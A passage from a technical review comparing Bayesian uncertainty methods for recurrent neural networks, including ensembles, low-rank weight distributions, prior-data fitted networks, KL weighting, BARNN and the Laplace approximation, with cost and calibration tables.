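| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.2 | 80 MB | 100 for 100 draws |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1.4 | 160 MB | 100 for 100 draws |
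| Bayes by Backprop with sharpening | 2.5 | 160 MB | 100 for 100 draws |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 400 MB | 5 |

Stochastic-gradient sampling is among the methods that need the most storage, because it keeps a complete set of weights for each sample. Fifty samples of this LSTM would take up 4 gigabytes.

An ensemble takes more computation to train and less to use, so the better choice depends on the number of predictions. If training takes 40 passes through the 929,000 words, and a training step takes three times as much computation as a prediction, an ensemble of five needs more training than Bayes by Backprop, and the extra is equivalent to about 400 million single-word predictions. The ensemble needs 95 fewer runs for each word it predicts, so its total computation is lower after about 4.2 million words.

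However, five forecasts give little information about the ends of an interval. If they were independent draws from one distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest would contain the next draw only 67% of the time. A 95% interval therefore depends on an assumed distribution, usually normal, with a standard deviation estimated from the five forecasts.

Direct comparisons have not settled whether ensembles or variational methods are more accurate. Farris and colleagues compared ensembles with several variational methods for predicting the energies of molecules and crystals, using networks with two hidden layers of 15 units. The ensembles made predictions faster and did better on most measures of accuracy and uncertainty. But the variational networks were competitive or better on calibration error, and on energy accuracy for a varied set of small molecules.

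Adding more members to an ensemble doesn't always make up for a weaker method. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) compares ordinary ensembles with ensembles that use posterior sampling, which took 8 to 12 times as long per member. On one small dataset, a single sampled member had an average log predictive density of −0.154, where higher is better. An ordinary ensemble of 8,000 members reached −0.292 with nearly 1,000 times the computation. Neither this comparison nor the one with molecules involved a recurrent network.

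### Low-rank weight distributions

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* reduces memory by changing what has a distribution. It writes each weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, as

W = ABᵀ

where A has m rows, B has n rows, and both have only r columns. Training learns an independent normal distribution for each entry of A and B. This takes 2r(m + n) numbers instead of the 2mn that Bayes by Backprop needs for W.

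The savings depend on the shape of the matrix. One experiment used an LSTM with two layers of 64 units to forecast the next hour's fine-particle pollution in Beijing from the previous 24 hours of 15 measurements. The second layer's recurrent matrix is 64 by 256, and a rank of 20 reduces it from 32,768 learned numbers to 12,800. A rank of 14 reduces the matrix for the 15 inputs only from 7,680 learned numbers to 7,588.

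For each forecast, the program drew A and B 150 times. It computed W once per draw and reused it at all 24 steps, following the rule of one draw per sequence. The table gives averages over four training runs, and its coverage figures are for nominal 95% intervals.

| Network | Learned numbers | Mean absolute error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 33,000 | 10.79 | – |
| Bayes by Backprop | 132,000 | 10.55 | 78.8% |
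| Low-rank version | 47,000 | 10.63 | 79.0% |
| Ensemble of five | 330,000 | 10.45 | 31.0% |

The parameter counts are only a rough guide. Five LSTMs with 33,000 weights each would have 165,000 in total, not 330,000, and the layers as described have about 54,000.

The low-rank network had about a third as many learned numbers as Bayes by Backprop, and the differences in accuracy and coverage between the two were within the variation from run to run. Its coverage of 79.0% was the best in this table but still 16 points below the 95% target. A supplementary comparison included SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the successive weights near the end of training. SWAG covered 97.3% of outcomes with a similar error, but it stored 1.18 million numbers and its intervals averaged 87 units wide. Normal intervals would need to be about 68 units wide to reach 95% coverage at SWAG's root mean square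 error of 17.3.

The ensemble's 31% coverage is suspiciously low. The experimental details describe a noise variance estimated from the ensemble's validation errors, but intervals that included this variance should have covered far more outcomes. The published intervals may therefore reflect only the disagreement between members, in which case the comparison uses credible intervals as if they were predictive intervals.

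The low-rank LSTM did much better at recognising unfamiliar data. It was more uncertain about a random case from Guangzhou, which has a different climate, than about a random case from Beijing 71% of the time. The figure was 73% for the ensemble and 49% for Bayes by Backprop, which is no better than chance. This supports the idea that the correlated weights of a low-rank distribution help where independent weights fail, although the test covers only the ranking of the uncertainties, not the width of the intervals.

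Fewer learned numbers do not guarantee faster training. On the intensive-care data, the low-rank network took 532 seconds against 502 for Bayes by Backprop, because drawing and multiplying two small matrices is slower on a graphics processor than drawing one large one. The savings were larger on the film-review Transformer:

| Transformer | Learned numbers | Peak memory | Time for 25 training steps | Whole training |
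|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.9 million | 505 MB | 4.18 s | 7.7 min |
| Bayes by Backprop | 19.8 million | 721 MB | 6.45 s | 23.1 min |
| Low-rank version | 1.5 million | 358 MB | 5.88 s | 8.2 min |
| Ensemble of five | 49.6 million | 670 MB | 18.99 s | 64.7 min |

Each low-rank step was only 9% faster than a step of Bayes by Backprop, so most of the reduction in total training time must have another cause, perhaps that training stopped after fewer passes over the data. Prediction was only about 8% faster, even though the number of learned parameters fell from 3.9 million to 0.5 million. Making 100 draws on 872 reviews took 30.7 seconds instead of 33.5.

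For language models with billions of weights, even storing and training a mean and a standard deviation per weight can take too much memory and computation. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls Bayesian inference over all the weights "computationally prohibitive" at this scale. Its method freezes the original weights and learns a small low-rank correction to each adapted matrix. Only the on/off switches for the components of each correction have a distribution, and the method averages predictions over 10 draws of the switches. The same approach would take little computation for an RNN, but the credible intervals would leave out all uncertainty about the frozen weights.

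### Learning to infer in advance

A prior-data fitted network avoids computing a posterior over weights for each new dataset. Its developers train it once, on simulated datasets, to read a whole dataset and output the Bayesian prediction directly. To make it imitate a Bayesian RNN, they would repeat these steps many times:

1. The program draws a set of RNN weights from the prior.
2. It uses that RNN, with added noise, to generate a small dataset D and one further case with input x and outcome y.
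3. It gives D and x to the network in training, which outputs a probability distribution q(y | x, D).
4. It updates the network to reduce −log q(y | x, D).

The weights from step 1 never enter the loss, yet the loss leads to the right answer. Averaged over all the simulated datasets, it equals

E[KL(p(y | x, D) ‖ q(y | x, D))] + constant

where p(y | x, D) is the exact Bayesian prediction under the simulator's prior. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so a perfectly trained network would output the exact prediction. In practice it has limited capacity and sees a finite number of simulations, so the result is still an approximation.

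The output is a predictive distribution, which includes noise. Since the simulator can also provide the noise-free output, developers could train the network to predict that instead and get a credible interval from its predictions. This would be impossible with real data.

A single long training run replaces separate training for each forecasting task. The network can then forecast a new series in one pass over the available data and the new input, without further training or repeated draws. This suits a company with thousands of short series better than a laboratory with one long one. Each forecast still requires processing the available data, and in a standard Transformer this computation grows with the square of the number of data points.

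Changing the prior means repeating the long training run, whereas with Bayes by Backprop it means retraining one small network. The simulations also have to resemble the real series. If they contain no sudden jumps, the network will not have learned to predict one, and its intervals after a real jump may be badly wrong. Besher and colleagues raise the same concern about large pretrained forecasting models, which can produce probabilistic forecasts with little or no training on the task. They say it is uncertain how well these models' calibration carries over to new kinds of data.

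## How far the architecture and the training procedure must change

Alaa and van der Schaar write that Bayesian methods "require major alterations to the RNN architecture and training". A method can change the network's layout (its layers, gates and connections), the form of its weights, or its training procedure. Most variational methods keep the layout but change the form of the weights and the training procedure.

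| Method | Layout | Weights | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Same, with masks on inputs and states | One value each, dropped at random | Dropout and weight decay |
| Bayes by Backprop | Same | A mean and a standard deviation each | Random draws and a KL term |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | Same | Several saved sets | Added noise |
| BARNN | Small extra network | One value each, rescaled and randomised at every step | Random draws and a KL term |
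| Laplace approximation | Same | The trained values and a width for each | Same, then one more pass through the data |
| Conformal prediction | Same | One value each | Same, with some data held out |

Before sampling the posterior of their image classifier, Izmailov and colleagues had to replace its batch normalisation and choose a smoother activation function, which made HMC accept more proposals. They used the CNN-LSTM for film reviews unchanged. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* provides random layers that directly replace the ordinary layers of Keras, a neural network library. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Attention Recurrent Neural Network for Heterogeneous Time Series Imputation*, Qian, Ibrahim and Dobson (2024) took a network that fills gaps in hospital, traffic and air-quality records and made it Bayesian by changing only the weights of its recurrent cell.

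### One draw per sequence and fast LSTM code

Much of the speed of LSTMs on graphics processors comes from code that runs a whole layer over a whole sequence in one call. This code takes the weight matrices as an input and uses them at every step, so a program that draws the weights before the call automatically uses the same draw for the whole sequence.

Dropout on the hidden state is harder to use with optimized library code for recurrent layers because the mask acts inside the loop over time steps. Keras switches to slower code when the user turns on recurrent dropout. A program can instead set the dropped units' rows in the recurrent matrices to zero before calling the library, but then every sequence in the minibatch gets the same mask. Separate masks for each sequence require a custom loop.

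### Priors, starting widths and noisy gradients

Bayes by Backprop and ordinary training with weight decay both use a prior, though in weight decay it is implicit. Adding 20w² to the total loss for each weight w is equivalent to using a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/40. The choice of prior matters more for a Bayesian network because the prior also sets the width of the posterior where the data provide little information about the weights.

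The programmer must also choose the weights' initial standard deviations. Suppose an LSTM has 650 hidden units with values of about 0.5. If each recurrent weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, the input to a gate has random noise with a standard deviation of about 6.4. Many gates are then almost fully open or shut at random, and little gradient passes through them. Lowering each weight's standard deviation to 0.05 reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.64.

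In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) started the standard deviation of every weight at about 0.05. The prior's standard deviation was 0.158, so the distribution of a weight that the data did not constrain had to become about three times as wide during training. If training stops before this happens, the credible interval partly reflects the starting value. Low-rank weights, which are formed by multiplying two thin matrices, need their own starting rule. In the second LSTM layer of *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, initializing both thin matrices with the usual spread for a dense matrix would make the initial weights about a third as large as intended.

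Random draws also make the gradients noisier. In the earlier example where the loss is a parabola with curvature h, the gradient for a weight's standard deviation is hσε² before adding the KL term. This gradient averages hσ, but its standard deviation is 1.4 times that average, even if the program uses the full dataset. Averaging over 100 draws would reduce the gradient's standard deviation to 14% of the average, but would take 100 times as much computation. In a real network, the noise on all the other weights makes the gradient noisier still.

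Qian and colleagues found that their Bayesian network, with twice as many parameters in its Bayesian layers, easily got stuck in poor solutions. They therefore froze the Bayesian layers for most of training, so that the network behaved like an ordinary one, and unfroze them every 100 steps. When they hid 10% of the values, the Bayesian version of the basic recurrent network filled the gaps more accurately than the best ordinary version on five of six datasets, by about 0.5% to 4%. The change therefore did not harm accuracy much, but these results do not separate the effect of freezing from that of the random weights.

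Their intervals are harder to assess because they used only 10 draws, too few to locate the ends of a 95% interval, and they show an example but do not report coverage.

### The weight on the KL term

Many programmers multiply the KL term by an adjustable weight λ:

F = −E[log p(D | w)] + λ KL(q ‖ p(w))

If q can take any shape, the distribution that minimises this loss is proportional to p(w) p(D | w)^(1/λ), which is the posterior that would result if every observation had occurred 1/λ times. Lowering λ therefore resembles cooling the posterior, except that cooling also sharpens the prior.

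In one example, a weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its 24 measurements average 1 and have noise of standard deviation 1. The fitted distribution is normal, with variance 1/(24/λ + 1) and mean 24/λ times that variance.

| KL weight λ | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Share of the correct posterior inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.54 | −0.36 to 1.77 | almost 100% |
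| 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.57 to 1.35 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.064 | 0.87 to 1.12 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 16% |

When λ falls from 1 to 0.01, the mean hardly changes but the interval becomes ten times narrower, so someone who checks only forecast accuracy will not notice the narrowing.

Programmers can easily give the KL term the wrong weight by accident. Most training code averages the prediction loss over the examples instead of adding it up, so the KL term must be divided by the number of examples too. If the programmer forgets this in the example above, λ is in effect 24. The fitted distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the data have had very little effect on it. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* recommends starting with a weight of one over the number of training examples or one over the number of batches, depending on how the layer computes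 its loss.

It then recommends adjusting the KL weight according to validation performance. This is reasonable for getting good predictions, but it makes the width of the posterior a tuning choice, so a forecaster who does this should calibrate the intervals on separate data afterwards. Annealing, which starts with a small KL weight and raises it during training, avoids this problem if the weight reaches its correct value and training continues long enough for the standard deviations to adjust.

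### Batch normalisation and augmented data

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, which for separate training sequences is normally a product with one factor per sequence. Batch normalisation prevents this factorisation because it subtracts the minibatch average from each unit's values and divides by their standard deviation. In a minibatch of two sequences, a unit's value of 1 for one sequence becomes −1 if its value for the other is 3, but +1 if the other value is −1. The network's output for a sequence therefore depends on the other sequences in the minibatch, so the likelihood p(D | w) depends on how the program divided the data into minibatches.

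Izmailov and colleagues avoided this by using a kind of normalisation that treats each image separately. Coscia and colleagues tried batch normalisation in networks that solve physical equations and found that it worsened all their uncertainty estimates. This is a smaller obstacle for RNNs because they can use layer normalisation, which averages over the units of a single sequence.

Data augmentation causes a different problem, because altered copies of a sequence are not new observations. If a program makes ten slightly altered copies of each of the 24 measurements above and counts them all as independent, the effect is almost the same as setting λ to 0.1, and the interval is about three times too narrow. Applying a new random alteration on every pass without increasing the count avoids this error, but the average log-likelihood over random alterations still does not correspond to a proper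 likelihood. The random alterations also make the log posterior random, which interferes with HMC's acceptance test.

Overlapping forecast windows can make the posterior too narrow even without augmentation. Suppose a network forecasts the next five hours, and the training set has one window starting at every hour. Most outcomes then appear as targets in five windows. If the program treats the windows as independent, but the repeated targets give the same information about the weights, the posterior will be too narrow by a factor of about 2.2.

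### BARNN and weights that change at every step

BARNN, the 2025 method whose weights vary over time, goes further than the other variational methods. Coscia and colleagues present it as a way to make any recurrent network Bayesian with minimal modifications. Each layer keeps an ordinary matrix of trained weights, Ω, and the weights it uses at step t are

ωₜ = αₜ Ω (1 + ε)

where ε is a fresh standard normal number for each weight. The scale αₜ is a single positive number per layer. A small extra network, the encoder, computes it from the previous output and an earlier hidden state. The loss at each step is

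−E[log p(yₜ | y₀, …, yₜ₋₁, ωₜ)] + KL(q(ωₜ | y₀, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(ωₜ))

and training minimises its average over the steps. Anyone copying the printed training algorithms should note that they subtract the KL term from the loss, which contradicts this formula and must be a misprint.

The user does not have to choose a prior. Coscia and colleagues show that the prior which minimises the average loss is the average of q over all training sequences. They approximate it with a normal distribution for each weight, with mean βₜΩ and standard deviation γₜ|Ω|, where βₜ is the average of αₜ over the minibatch and γₜ is its root mean square. The KL term for each weight is then

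½[(αₜ − βₜ)²/γₜ² + αₜ²/γₜ² − 1 − 2 log(αₜ/γₜ)]

Ω cancels out, so the KL term penalises only differences in αₜ between sequences, not large weights. It is zero if αₜ is the same for every sequence.

These formulas give every weight a standard deviation equal to the size of its mean, whatever αₜ is. A sum of 100 equal terms, each using a different weight, has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, however much data the network is trained on. Each sequence has its own weights at each step, so a new sequence does not narrow the distribution of the weights for earlier ones. Training fits Ω and the encoder as single values, so the method leaves out uncertainty about them. The credible intervals therefore reflect learned randomness in the forecast, which may be well calibrated, but not a posterior for one constant set of weights.

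If the code uses the KL term at full strength, the encoder must also give almost the same scale, αₜ, to every sequence. In an LSTM layer with 1,024 units, the recurrent matrices have 4.2 million weights. If αₜ differs between sequences by 1% either side of its average, the KL term for these weights is about 630 nats per step, while the prediction loss for one symbol is at most a few nats.

Coscia and colleagues first tested the prior in a small non-recurrent network on simulated series, each an average of five sine waves. They used 1,024 series for training and 100 for testing. The mean squared error was 0.081 for the ordinary network, 0.048 for dropout at a rate of 0.2, and 0.043 for BARNN. Replacing BARNN's prior with a log-uniform one raised the mean squared error only to 0.045 and the calibration error from 0.049 to 0.050. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, differed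 more, at −0.092 with the log-uniform prior and −0.166 with BARNN's own.

They then forecast the solutions of three physical equations for 320 steps, feeding each forecast back in as the next input. The training series had only 140 steps. These equations have no random noise, so leaving out a noise term does no harm. The table compares BARNN with dropout and with a method that adds noise to the input.

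| Equation | Calibration error: BARNN | Dropout | Input noise | Root mean square error: BARNN | Dropout | Input noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.217 | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.090 |

BARNN had the lowest calibration error on all three equations, though its lead over input noise was small on two of them. It was not more accurate than dropout. More tuning might have improved the dropout results. Coscia and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.2 and write that higher rates worsened the uncertainty, but in their own validation runs a rate of 0.5 cut the calibration error from 0.120 to 0.065 on the second equation and from 0.135 to 0.078 on the third. Those runs used a single random start, and the higher rate increased the forecast error.

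The only recurrent network in these experiments was an LSTM with 25 million weights that generated chemical formulas as strings of text. It was trained on about 1.9 million molecules and then produced 50,000 new strings.

| Network | Valid molecules | New molecules | Error in the distribution of molecular weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 93.0% | 92.8% | 12.3 |
| LSTM with dropout | 94.6% | 94.3% | 10.4 |
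| BARNN | 95.1% | 95.4% | 2.5 |

BARNN also made about 30% fewer mistakes than the dropout LSTM in closing rings, which requires remembering a digit from much earlier in the string. These results are decent for text generation, but they do not measure uncertainty, so there is not yet evidence that BARNN gives good credible intervals for a recurrent network.

Its changes to the code are also larger than "minimal modifications" suggests. The weights at each step depend on earlier states, so the program cannot pass a whole sequence to the standard fast LSTM code. The encoder is small, though, with fewer than 50,000 parameters in the physics experiments.

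### Adding a posterior after training

Some Bayesian methods work on an already trained network, although Alaa and van der Schaar present this ability as an advantage over Bayesian methods. Monte Carlo dropout works on any network trained with suitable dropout, and the Laplace approximation does not require dropout.

It starts from the trained weights ŵ, which should be at a peak of the posterior. Ordinary training with weight decay aims for such a peak. The gradient there is zero, so close to the peak

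log p(w | D) ≈ log p(ŵ | D) − ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ)

where H describes how sharply the log posterior curves downwards in each direction. This is the log of a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The weights can vary a lot in directions where the loss is nearly flat and very little where it rises steeply. Like the jackknife, which relies on a closely related matrix, the method suffers if training stopped well before the minimum.

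The exact curvature can have the wrong sign in some directions, which would give a negative variance, so programs replace it with an estimate that is never negative. The simplest estimate sums the squared gradients from the training examples. The empirical version uses the gradients for the observed labels, while a more accurate version averages over the possible labels, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities. For the usual classification and regression losses, the more accurate version equals the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. For large networks, programs usually keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which again treats the weights as independent.

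There are two ways to turn this distribution into forecasts. A program can draw weights and run the network with each set, or it can treat the output as a linear function of the weights near ŵ. The linear version gives the variance directly:

Var[f(x)] ≈ JᵀH⁻¹J

where J is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For a single forecast, backpropagation through time gives J in one backward pass, without any random draws. Each weight's gradient adds up its effects at all time steps, so the formula automatically treats the weights as constant through the sequence.

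The earlier network with one weight shows the drawback of the linear approximation. Its weight w had mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.05, and its forecast after ten steps was w¹⁰. The gradient at the mean is 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.87, so the linear approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.19 and a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.73. The correct interval runs from 0.11 to 0.98. The linear interval contains about 92% of the posterior probability, close to the intended 95%, but everything it misses is above its upper end. At step 1 the two intervals are identical, so the error comes from the repeated multiplication.

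Duffield and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation on the film-review CNN-LSTM, using their software library, posteriors. The network had 2.7 million weights, and they trained it on 25,000 reviews and tested it on another 25,000. They compared Laplace with ordinary training, variational inference and stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), all with the same prior.

- Drawing weights from the Laplace approximation and running the real network gave poor predictions, whichever estimate of the curvature they used.
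- The linear version did better, especially with the Gauss–Newton matrix. A likely reason is that random draws often land far from ŵ, where the curvature at the peak no longer describes the loss.
- Variational inference and the stochastic-gradient sampler did best, and clearly beat ordinary training. Linearising the network made variational inference worse.
- Cooling greatly improved the normal approximations but barely helped the sampler, which suggests that the approximations caused most of the problem.

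The sampler required very little change to the training code, since it only adds noise to gradient descent with momentum. Duffield and colleagues also ran 35 of these samplers separately and averaged the final networks in groups of 15, which worked slightly better than averaging 27 samples from one longer run. Results got worse when they turned off the noise, which reduces the method to an ordinary deep ensemble.

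A Bayesian method can be applied after training, but its simplest version performed poorly on the one recurrent network in this comparison. The experiment also tested classification, not intervals. A forecaster could apply the Laplace approximation only to the output layer, where even the full matrix is small. With 64 hidden units and one output, the matrix is 65 by 65. But this leaves out all uncertainty about the recurrent weights.

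### What software could take over

Several of these changes are routine enough for a library to handle. It can draw the weights, keep them fixed through a sequence, count the KL term once and divide it correctly, and choose sensible starting widths. The posteriors library already lets users switch between Laplace, variational inference and sampling by changing a few lines, without changing the network's code. It also accepts any likelihood, so a forecaster can use a heavy-tailed noise distribution.

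Getting a better Laplace approximation for RNNs also seems to be partly a software problem. K-FAC approximates a layer's curvature matrix by combining two smaller matrices, which keeps some of the correlations between weights. For the recurrent weights of a 650-unit LSTM layer, the two matrices have about 7 million entries, compared with nearly 3 trillion in the full matrix. Researchers extended K-FAC to recurrent networks in 2018, but the 2024 version of the posteriors library did not include it. Duffield and colleagues had designed the library to work with any network, which makes it harder to support methods that depend on the type of layer.

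The harder obstacles are the noisy gradients and the choice of approximation. Software can reduce the noise, but this usually takes more computation. It can't determine whether treating the weights as independent is good enough for a particular series, or choose the KL weight from forecast accuracy alone. But a library could report coverage on held-out sequences by default, beside the forecast error, which would catch many of the mistakes described here without any change to the network.
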